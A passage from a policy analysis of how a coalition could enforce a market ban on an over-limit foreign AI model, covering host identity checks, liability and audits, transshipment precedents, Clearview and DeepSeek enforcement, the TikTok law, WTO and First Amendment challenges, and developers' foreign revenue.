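The 50% threshold would also miss some firms that a coalition cares about. Suppose Larch's founders move to Singapore, own 60% of a new company themselves and sell the rest to American investors. The new company could still train its models in a non-member state, but no company based in such a state would own any of it. Anthropic's rule has a broader clause covering firms subject to control from a barred country, but somebody has to judge what counts as control.

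A presumption against uninspected models handles this better. If officials ask for Larch's training records no matter who sells it, the founders gain nothing by moving their company to Singapore. Officials would still consider ownership when deciding which records to distrust and working out where the money goes.

### What hosts would have to know

Governments could require cloud hosts to check who their customers are, as banks already must. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model with potential for malicious use.

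A market ban would require hosts to know which model a customer is running, because the customer itself may be a respectable domestic company. This is easy for models in the host's own catalogue, which it could limit to those on the coalition's register. But many customers rent bare chips and load their own software, which the host normally cannot see. Requiring hosts to inspect it would expose lawful customers' trade secrets and personal data.

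A reasonable compromise would apply only to customers who rent many chips for long periods, which anyone selling Larch to the public would need to do. These customers would declare which model they run, and the host would keep the declaration and let inspectors with grounds for suspicion test the service. The duty would not cover anyone who runs a single copy for private use or uses their own hardware.

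Identity checks alone are less reliable. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Qian reports that account sellers respond by faking documents or recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the checks. In May, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, and the operator returned within days. An identity check at a domestic host would have the advantage that police could visit the person named on the account.

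### Liability, audits and informants

Deployer liability would put the duty on the company that builds a model into a product or runs it for its own business. Large companies can meet this duty. DoorDash, for example, told investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. The software company that left Larch off its bill of materials should be liable, but not a bakery that bought an accounting package in good faith.

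The fine needed to deter companies depends on their chance of being caught. If using Larch saves a software company $300,000 a year and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $3 million to make cheating unprofitable. If they catch half, it has to exceed $600,000.

Audits can raise that chance if they are repeated and unannounced. Zhang and colleagues warn that a service may switch models after passing a test. An inspector posing as a customer could send test questions several times a year and demand records from any service whose answers look wrong.

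Informants may be more useful still, because engineers know which model they installed. The United States already pays people who expose false declarations of origin. In 2012 the Japanese company Toyo Ink agreed to pay $45 million to settle claims that it had declared Chinese and Indian pigment as Japanese or Mexican to avoid import duties. The pigment had been finished in Japan and Mexico, but the US government argued that this did not change its origin. The informant, who ran a competing manufacturer, received almost $7.9 million. An engineer who knew that Alder was a lightly tuned Larch could report a similar offence. Rewards would work less well against anonymous resellers, who have few employees and no assets that a court could easily seize.

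### What rules against transshipment have achieved

Governments have spent decades trying to stop traders from sending restricted goods through third countries. Enforcement can be slow, as it has been with solar panels. The United States imposed duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012, and manufacturers moved the last stages of production to South-East Asia. A small American competitor asked for an investigation in 2022. The following year the Commerce Department found that five of the eight companies it had examined were evading the duties through Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam. The United States then imposed new duties on those four countries, and by 2025 American manufacturers were asking for duties on India, Indonesia and Laos as well.

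Controls on exports to Russia have raised prices more than they have reduced supply. The KSE Institute in Kyiv estimated that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield, such as chips, were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere.

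In both cases officials could follow the goods through trade statistics, which show changes such as a sudden rise in solar exports from Cambodia. AI is much harder to track, and the congressional investigators concluded that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use free Chinese models. AI sellers also need only a new company and some rented servers, rather than a factory in the next country. A coalition should therefore expect to do worse against small resellers than customs officers do against smugglers, and perhaps better against big software companies, which have more to lose.

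In the 1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of new CFCs a year into the United States, often labelled as recycled because the Montreal Protocol allowed trade in recycled CFCs. The protocol's members agreed in 1997 to license all CFC imports and exports. A halt agreement that permits models from before a certain date would create a similar incentive to mislabel, and someone could sell a version of Larch as an old model with a few improvements.

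CFC smuggling declined as old equipment wore out and substitutes became cheap. Under a halt agreement, the incentive to resell banned models would probably grow over time, because lawful models would improve slowly or not at all while non-members kept training better ones.

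## How can the rules be enforced against a provider with no office in the coalition?

Most of the resellers, cloud hosts and software companies that bring Larch into a member state have staff and bank accounts there, but Larch's developer may have neither. A regulator can still fine the developer but may have trouble collecting the money, as European privacy regulators did with Clearview AI.

### Fines that nobody pays

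Clearview is an American company that has copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. France added €5.2 million in 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total almost €96 million. By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of them, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025).

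Clearview has no known offices or assets in the EU, and the United States does not treat foreign regulators' fines as binding. Regulators have also had difficulty delivering the paperwork. Greece tried through its consulate in New York, but "no representative showed up to receive it", according to a consular document quoted by Solomon. Three years after the Italian fine, a member of Italy's privacy authority was still asking the US Federal Trade Commission for help notifying the company, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", and so far it has not been enforced.

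Britain is the only country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. A tribunal quashed the £7.5 million penalty in 2023, and a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). It has yet to rule.

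Some campaigners now want the people who run the company prosecuted. The Austrian group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025, hoping they would risk arrest if they travelled to Europe. A coalition could threaten Larch's executives in the same way, though nobody knows yet whether the Austrian case will succeed.

The Clearview case suggests that a market ban would be easier to enforce than privacy law. European regulators want the company to delete photographs from servers in America, which only Clearview can do. A ban would only require it to stop supplying Europeans, and Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. That may be partly because customers risk penalties. Sweden fined its own police authority about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator has warned organisations that they could be penalised too.

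### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek has no premises outside China, but unlike Clearview it offers its service to the public everywhere. Four regulators have dealt with it, with different results.

| Regulator | What it wanted | What DeepSeek did | What the app stores did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy (January 2025) | An end to processing Italians' data | Withdrew its app but left the website open | Nothing, since the app had already gone |
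| South Korea, privacy (February 2025) | A pause until the app met Korean law | Suspended downloads for ten weeks and made some changes | Nothing beyond DeepSeek's own suspension |
| Italy, consumer protection (April 2025) | Clearer warnings about false answers | Attended a hearing and made binding commitments | Not involved |
| Berlin, privacy (May 2025) | Withdrawal of the app, or proper protection of data sent to China | Did not comply | Refused to block the app |

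DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's privacy authority, that it had never entered the Italian market and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found that existing users could still log in through the website and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data at once (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). The website stayed up, and officials at Italy's consumer authority were still testing the chatbot in December 2025.

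By then DeepSeek was cooperating with that authority. It promised to add warnings and terms of service in Italian, which would be the first time it had adapted its site for any country, according to AGCM (2025). The warnings were in place by April 2026, although another Italian regulator has ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data.

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. The company named a local agent on 10 February and suspended its app five days later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*, although the web version stayed open. In April it stopped sending the content of users' prompts to another Chinese company. It also accepted some of the regulator's recommendations and published a privacy policy in Korean, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The app returned to the stores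 on 28 April.

The Korean regulator offered DeepSeek a fairly easy way back into the market. A coalition could make a similar offer for the smaller model in Larch's family, whose developer would only have to open its training records. It could make no such offer for Larch itself, because no change of policy can undo a training run thirty times over the limit.

Berlin's data protection commissioner decided against a fine because she could not enforce it in China, according to The Edge Singapore. Instead, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Both companies refused to block it, and she was planning a formal complaint to them at the end of the year, according to her office's *Jahresbericht 2025*.

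Such notices are not binding. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that they make app stores judge complicated privacy disputes. A market ban could avoid this problem with a binding order that names the product, so Apple would not have to decide whether Larch is lawful.

### Companies that a court can reach

Most of the work of enforcement would fall on intermediaries. Each can close some ways of getting at Larch and leaves others open.

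| Intermediary | What an order would stop | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | New downloads and updates | The website, and copies already on phones |
| Cloud hosts | Running Larch on their servers for customers | Servers outside the coalition |
| Payment firms | Subscriptions and API bills paid by card or bank transfer | Free use and cryptocurrency |
| Internet providers | Ordinary connections to the website and API | Connections disguised by a VPN |
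| Model repositories | The most convenient download | Copies elsewhere |

Payment firms may be the most useful of these for putting pressure on a developer. Levchenko and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), bought goods advertised in spam e-mails and traced where the money went. The sellers used thousands of web addresses, but three banks handled the payments for 95% of the advertised goods. A seller can replace a blocked web address in minutes but needs much longer to find a new bank. Blocking payments would not affect free services, which are all that many individuals use.

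An EU ban on AI apps that create fake nude pictures took effect in December 2026, and the European Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach users through their platforms, including app stores (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

### The TikTok law

The United States has gone furthest in making intermediaries responsible for a foreign company's product. A law of April 2024 gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that date, unless ByteDance had sold, app stores could not distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies could not support it. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $5,000 for every American user who reached the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a single company could in theory owe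 $850 billion. The law didn't punish users or require internet providers to block anything.

The threat of penalties led TikTok to shut down its US service on the evening of 18 January, the day after the Supreme Court upheld the law, and led Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. TikTok restored its service the next day, after Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google did not restore the app to their stores until 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. In the meantime, TikTok invited Android users to download the app from its own website.

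Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. The sale closed in January 2026, a year late. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. ByteDance also licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, and critics in Congress doubt that the law allows this.

A coalition could copy the penalty. If Larch had ten million users in member states, an app store that kept offering it would risk $50 billion, far more than any app earns a store. But the year of postponements shows that such a law depends heavily on governments' willingness to enforce it. A halt agreement would need to stop any member from exempting its own app stores, especially if that member is home to Apple and Google. Forcing a sale of Larch would be pointless, since a new owner would sell the same model.

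### Requiring a representative

The EU's AI Act requires a developer outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, so that regulators have a local contact. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the rules, it has to resign and tell the Commission why. Open-weight models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Larch is over the compute threshold for systemic risk, so its developer would need a representative even if it published the weights. An open-weight release of the smaller sibling would be exempt.

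Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test such models itself and to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine falls on the developer, though, and its representative could be a small law office with no assets worth seizing. Against a company like Clearview, which never appointed the representative that the GDPR requires, the Commission could only send demands to its office in New York.

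A 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance, which also covers AI systems such as chatbots, lets national authorities order online companies to restrict access to a website if it poses a serious risk and nothing else works. A coalition could also ask foreign developers of admitted models for a deposit and keep it if they broke the rules.

Brazil has shown that requiring a provider to name a legal representative can work if the government is prepared to block the service. The social network X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 and refused to name a representative. A Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block it and collected part of its unpaid fines from the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, another company controlled by Elon Musk. X named a representative, paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) and was back online less than six weeks after the block began. X had a reason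 to comply because it stood to lose some 20 million Brazilian users, a pressure that Clearview did not face in Europe because it had no customers there.

### How many people get around a block

Internet providers usually block a site by altering the directory that turns a web address into a server's numerical address. Users can get round this by choosing a different directory in their settings. Providers can also block the numerical address itself, but this may block many other sites that share it. X, which Brazil had blocked, briefly became available again to some users there in September 2024 after it began routing traffic through Cloudflare, whose servers also carry many other Brazilian websites.

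The best studies of what users do after a site is blocked concern film piracy. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of court-ordered blocks in Britain. All the large internet providers applied the blocks, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers followed individuals' browsing records and compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

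When Britain blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, the site's users moved to other pirate sites or to VPNs, which route a connection through another country, and did not use legal services more. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 reduced piracy and increased the use of paid services. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016) found that after the largest round, which blocked 53 sites in November 2014, visits to those sites fell by 90% and total piracy among affected users fell by 22%. The researchers' centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives money from the film industry, which wants more blocking, but the finding about The Pirate Bay gave that position little support.

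A coalition should therefore block every known service that offers Larch on the same day. It should expect blocking to work less well than it has for the film industry. A person who gives up a pirate site can watch the same film on Netflix, but no lawful model is as good as Larch. When Italy's privacy regulator objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI itself shut out Italian visitors for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to get around the block rose. Larch's developer would probably not try to keep out visitors from member states.

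VPN use can grow quickly. After Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million, according to the regulator Ofcom. By November the number had fallen to around 900,000. Even the peak was only about 2% of the population, although these figures leave out VPNs that run in a browser or on an office network. Most people don't bother with a VPN if there is an easier option. Within a week after Brazil blocked X, the rival network Bluesky had gained 2.6 million users, most of them Brazilian.

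Businesses have less to gain from a VPN, because it does not hide their contracts and payments from an inspector.

### Weights on private machines

None of these measures affects weights that people have already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week someone leaked the weights as a torrent, a file that users pass directly between their computers. Meta had copies removed from public sites, but the torrent kept circulating. Later that year the French developer Mistral released a model by posting a torrent link. Removing Larch's page from a repository would therefore only make the model harder to find.

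A model's size offers some protection against private use for a while. If Larch has a trillion weights, the file is still 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, far more than most home computers can hold in memory. Most private users would have to rent servers, where a host might notice them, or use a small model distilled from Larch. DeepSeek's smallest distilled models can run on a laptop.

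A government could make private use a crime. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology into the United States, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Critics pointed out that it might cover a person who downloaded DeepSeek. Congress has not passed it. To enforce such a law, the government would have to search people's computers for a file that they can rename, and milder attempts have worked poorly. Between 2003 and 2008 the American recording industry brought cases against about 35,000 people for sharing music, but people kept sharing it. Threatening private users would also catch very few of them and lose the coalition some public support.

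Stopping commercial use is enough to put pressure on Larch's developer, which earns little from private users. It is also nearly enough to protect members' own firms, because those firms' most valuable customers are businesses.

A market ban can't by itself keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, who need only one copy. Banning private use wouldn't fix this either, because a hacker in a non-member state can run Larch lawfully and use it to attack a hospital inside the coalition.

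## Would a ban survive trade law and the courts?

Larch's developer could also try to have the ban struck down. Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and American and EU courts generally don't let companies rely on WTO rules. The developer would therefore have to persuade its own government to bring a WTO case, or argue in a member state's courts that the ban breaks that state's own law.

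### What WTO members have promised

One WTO agreement, the GATT, covers goods, and another, the GATS, covers services. Both require "most-favoured-nation" treatment, which means a country must treat each WTO member's suppliers at least as well as it treats any other country's. A country's promises to open its services markets are narrower because they bind it only in the sectors it has listed, as *Between a rock and a hard place* explains.

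A hosted model is very probably a service. What Larch's API does for the insurer resembles data processing, which the United States, the EU and many others committed to open to foreign suppliers in the 1990s. Those commitments weren't written with chatbots in mind, but a commitment can cover technology that came later. In a 2009 case, the WTO's Appellate Body read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings as covering music sent over the internet.

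Downloaded weights are harder to classify. Weights on a disk would be part of a good, but WTO members have still not settled whether electronic transmissions are goods or services, a question they began examining in 1998 (Jose, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, 2026). American export law treated weights as technology. A January 2025 rule created a category for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

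Whether model weights count as goods or services matters because the GATT forbids nearly all import bans on goods, whatever the product. If weights are goods, even a country that never opened its computer services market to foreign suppliers would need an exception to bar their download. The equal-treatment rule applies to both goods and services, so a ban that admits members' AI but refuses similar AI from non-members would break it either way.

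A coalition might prefer a tariff to a ban, such as the 40% charge on foreign AI services considered earlier. WTO members had promised since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but the promise lapsed in March 2026. The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted a two-year extension. The WTO's General Council met in October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. 67 members have adopted an e-commerce agreement that rules out such duties among themselves, and a group of 23 made a similar promise in May. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that opponents have so far kept the 67-member agreement out of the WTO's own rules.

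A member state outside these groups therefore has more freedom to tax Larch than it had a year ago, though the lapsed promise never covered bans. A tax would still have to respect equal treatment and the state's other trade agreements. Officials would also struggle to value what they were taxing, and a 40% tax on a free download would raise nothing.

### Antigua's case against the United States

The closest precedent for a ban on Larch's API is a dispute over online gambling. Antigua and Barbuda licensed casinos that took bets from Americans over the internet, which was a crime under US federal law. In March 2003, Antigua complained to the WTO that American laws together shut its companies out of the market, according to *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a case history from the US trade representative's office.

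The United States replied that it had never meant to open its gambling market. But it had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)", and the judges found that this included gambling. They also held that a ban on remote supply in effect limits the number of suppliers to zero, which breaks a promise of market access.

The United States then argued that it needed the laws to protect public morals and public order, since remote gambling attracts organised crime, fraud and children. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted this in 2005. It also overturned an earlier finding that the United States should have consulted Antigua first.

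The defence failed because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that its prohibitions applied to domestic and foreign bookmakers alike.

The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and a panel found in 2007 that it had not. The United States then moved to withdraw its promise on gambling, which WTO rules allow in return for compensation, and offered the EU commitments on storage and postal services, according to Public Citizen's *The WTO GATS and Gambling Policy*. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion, but that December an arbitrator set its losses at $21 million a year and said Antigua could seek permission to suspend American intellectual property rights up to that value.

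Antigua chose to seek a settlement instead. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that it had received no money by January 2025, when a senior official predicted that a deal would take almost another generation. The United States has said it made repeated offers and that Antigua's demands were extreme.

Antigua's dispute took four years and nine months to get from the complaint to the arbitrator's decision. A coalition that mainly needs time might accept a dispute that long, even if it expected to lose. But a superpower would be allowed to retaliate on a much larger scale than Antigua was, because the permitted amount depends on how much trade the complainant loses.

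### Extinction as a defence

A coalition could defend its ban as necessary to protect public order or human life. Judges would weigh how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work equally well.

The aim of a ban would be easy to defend, since no interest is more important than human survival. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but a ban could still be upheld. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body allowed governments to rely in good faith on "a divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion", and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies that reasoning to AI safety measures.

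The contribution is much harder to show, because a ban would not stop anyone from training Larch's successor abroad. The coalition would have to argue that lost sales will eventually change what foreign laboratories do. Brazil won a similar point in 2007, when it defended a ban on imported retreaded tyres. These tyres soon become waste, and mosquitoes that carry dengue breed in discarded tyres. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be necessary as part of a wider strategy, even though its benefits might take years to appear.

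Brazil lost anyway, because it had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc for reasons unrelated to mosquitoes. A halt coalition has a better reason to exempt its members, since they have accepted limits and inspections. That reason supports barring Larch, but not a harmless translation model that the coalition would bar only because the developer's government had not signed.

The US ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles suggests how to keep some pressure on governments. The United States lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998, partly because it demanded essentially its own method of protection and had negotiated seriously with only some exporters. It then began to accept programmes that were comparably effective, offered talks to the other exporters, and won in 2001 without lifting the ban. A coalition could likewise require a developer's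 home state to enforce an equivalent limit on training, whether or not that state signs the treaty. The Montreal Protocol has a similar exemption for non-members that comply.

| Rule | Equal treatment | Defence based on public order or human life |
|---|---|---|
| Bar all AI from non-members | Broken | Weak, since it bars harmless models too |
| Bar AI from states without an equivalent limit, signed or not | Probably broken | Better, if the coalition offers talks and accepts different methods |
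| Bar any model above a capability limit, whoever made it | Probably respected | Best, if the coalition applies the limit at home |

Even the last rule might break a market-access commitment, because a ban on capable models could count as a quota of zero for part of the sector. But that rule would be far easier to justify than one based on origin. The stage-by-stage inspection described earlier should also be defensible, provided foreign developers face the same tests and waiting times as domestic ones.

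The coalition's own exemptions could recreate the horse-racing problem. If it exempted American models that predate the agreement but not equally old Chinese ones, the difference would be hard to justify on safety grounds. Exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars would also have to be open to foreign developers.

### The security exception

Both agreements also let a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as a "war or other emergency in international relations".

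Russia relied on this clause to defend restrictions it imposed in 2016 on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory towards Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel had no power to review its decision, and the United States supported a similar view. The panel disagreed. Its report, published by the WTO (2019), set out a test with three parts:

1. The panel itself decides whether there was an emergency, such as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels don't qualify unless they raise defence or public-order concerns.
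2. The country defines its own security interests, but in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely it has to explain them.
3. The measure has to be a plausible way to protect those interests.

A WTO panel accepted that Russia faced an emergency because its relations with Ukraine had broken down in 2014. The United States failed to show one when it defended the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that Trump imposed in 2018. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each won a case against the tariffs in December 2022. The United States had pointed mainly to the world's excess steel capacity, which the panel did not accept as an emergency, according to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022). Later that month another panel rejected an American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label, finding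 that relations were strained but not close to breaking down.

These rulings would be a problem for a coalition that otherwise traded normally with non-members. The panels were looking for a crisis between states, and the danger from an unsafe training run abroad would come from a technology, even though it might threaten everyone. The coalition's case would be stronger if it treated the training run as a military threat. The MIRI draft allows steps beyond sanctions against a state that moves towards superintelligence, which suggests at least a latent conflict. That argument would cover Larch's developer, but it would be hard to extend to a non-member whose firms make translation software.

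A separate clause allows measures that carry out a country's duties under the United Nations Charter. A binding Security Council resolution requiring the ban would therefore settle whether trade law permits it. The United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so this would help only a coalition that both countries support or at least tolerate.

### Why governments rarely sue, and what happens if they do

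No government appears to have brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. The ban affected little trade, most countries it would have hurt soon joined, and few governments wanted to defend CFCs in public. A lawyer from the GATT secretariat had also advised the negotiators that a GATT exception could cover their trade rules.

Countries that agreed to trade rough diamonds only with one another, to stop diamond sales from funding civil wars, obtained a WTO waiver in 2003, which reduced the risk of a trade-law challenge. A halt coalition could ask for one too, but WTO members normally grant waivers by consensus, so a single large member outside the coalition could block it.

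The United States or China would have far more money at stake than the countries outside the Montreal Protocol did, but politics might still keep them from suing. China complained about Australia's 5G restrictions in a WTO committee in 2019 but does not seem to have asked for a panel. The United States would have to challenge a security defence after years of insisting that no panel may review one. It has also treated AI models as a security matter. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in 2026 by requiring a licence to supply them to any foreigner. The United States also now wants to reform the equal-treatment rule it would rely on.

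If a government did sue and win, the ruling might have no legal force. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing country can still appeal, and the ruling then has no legal force while the appeal is pending. *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* (小林, 2024) describes how the United States did this after losing the steel cases. According to FX Empire, it also announced that it did "not intend to remove" the tariffs as a result of the disputes.

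A coalition member could do the same if the United States sued. This would be harder if China sued, because China, the EU, Japan and several dozen other WTO members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves. Opponents may also retaliate without waiting for a final ruling. China did so over the steel tariffs, and a panel later found its duties unlawful. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes that decision as the first American win in the series. Without a working appeals process, such a ruling offers little protection to a small country whose exports already face new tariffs.

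### TikTok and the First Amendment

Domestic courts can stop a ban much faster than a trade dispute can. The risk is greatest in the United States, whose constitution protects speech unusually strongly, so it matters most if the US government leads the coalition.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the market. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. Because the law's main justification had nothing to do with what people said on the app, they applied "intermediate scrutiny". Under this test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court held that the goal of keeping China from collecting Americans' data was enough to justify the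 law under this test.

The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. Justice Sotomayor would have held outright that the law restricted speech, and Justice Gorsuch doubted that it was neutral about content, but both agreed that the law should stand.

The concern about data would also apply to Larch's consumer app, but not to weights running on an American host's servers, so the government would need a different justification for barring those. It could argue that Larch is dangerous wherever it runs, but it would have to produce evidence for that.

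Defenders of open-weight models argue that publishing weights is speech. Federal appeals courts have held that source code can be protected speech, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights for similar reasons, and others study them to learn how models work. Americans also have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it.

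The opposing argument is that weights are closer to a machine than to a text. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but training produces weights, and hardly anyone downloads them to read the numbers. Courts have also allowed limits on what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, accepting that the code was speech but holding that the order was aimed at its function. Whether a chatbot's answers are speech is also unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

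The argument from function seems stronger for a frontier model, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on weights. A limit on training compute would be the easiest rule to defend in court, because it doesn't depend on the content of a model's output. A capability test would be riskier if a model could fail it by explaining something that a textbook may lawfully explain. But capability tests are easier to defend under trade law, so an American government might want to use compute as the main rule and test only for actions, such as breaking into a computer network.

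A ban on Larch would be safer in court if Congress passed a statute for it than if a president ordered it. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the emergency-powers law he used doesn't let a president restrict trade in "informational materials". The 2024 TikTok law survived in court because Congress had passed it specifically for apps under foreign control.

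European courts have been more willing to accept restrictions on foreign media. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban that July. The judges gave weight to the ban being temporary and to RT still being able to do other work in the EU, such as research and interviews. A permanent ban on every model from a non-member state would be harder to defend on those grounds than a renewable ban on models that had failed inspection.

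## How much revenue would foreign developers lose, and would that change what they do?

Even a lawful ban puts little pressure on anyone unless it costs foreign developers real money. A rough estimate of the loss needs three numbers:

loss = coalition's share of revenue × (1 − share replaced elsewhere) × (1 − share that leaks through)

Suppose Larch's developer earns 40% of its revenue in countries that then join the coalition. It keeps 30% of that revenue through resellers and VPN users, so the ban cuts off 28% of its total revenue. The developer wins back a quarter of this loss by selling more in other countries, so its total revenue falls by 21%.

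The leak in this formula is a leak of payments, so a rehosted copy of Larch that earns its developer nothing counts as zero.

### What Chinese developers earn abroad

MiniMax depends on foreign customers more than most of its Chinese rivals. In the first half of 2026, it earned $70.8 million of its $116.6 million revenue, or 60.8%, outside mainland China, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026). The share was 72% a year earlier, but sales in China have since grown faster than sales abroad. According to the prospectus for its January 2026 share listing, the United States alone accounted for about a fifth of revenue.

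If a US-led coalition accounted for three-quarters of MiniMax's foreign sales, those sales would make up about 46% of the company's revenue. If 10% of them got past the ban and MiniMax replaced a quarter of the rest, it would have lost 31% of its revenue, or $36 million over that half-year. Its net loss for the same six months was $358 million, so the ban would have increased that loss by at most a tenth.

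Sales are growing quickly, and so is the revenue at risk. MiniMax's founder said in August that annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, had passed $800 million, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). Zhipu's August figure was $1.6 billion, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026).

It is unclear how much of Zhipu's revenue comes from abroad, but the company has probably become more exposed to foreign bans. In the first half of 2025, it earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. A year later, 86.5% came from its API and online platform (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). A foreign government can cut off these services more easily than models installed on customers' machines.

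Moonshot is still private, and its foreign revenue reportedly overtook its Chinese revenue in early 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek have less to lose. Alibaba took in 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, mostly from shopping and cloud computing in China, so foreign AI sales are a tiny share of its revenue. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, but High-Flyer funded its growth, and it gives its best models away.

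### What American developers earn abroad

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which makes it the best-documented American case. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and about 47% of its sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Those partners have offices and bank accounts in most of the likely member states, so little revenue would escape a ban.

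Anthropic doesn't sell in China, so its foreign revenue, which is 33% of its total, comes from countries that together produce about 57% of world output. If those countries buy AI in proportion to their output, a middle-powers coalition that had just reached its threshold of 20% of world output would account for about 12% of Anthropic's revenue (33% × 20/57).

The table compares that coalition with a US-led one facing MiniMax. The shares replaced and leaked are guesses, and the rows for all foreign markets assume that the developer can't replace any sales.

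| Market closed | Developer | Coalition's share | Replaced | Leaked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle powers, at the 20% threshold | Anthropic | 12% | 25% | 10% | 8% |
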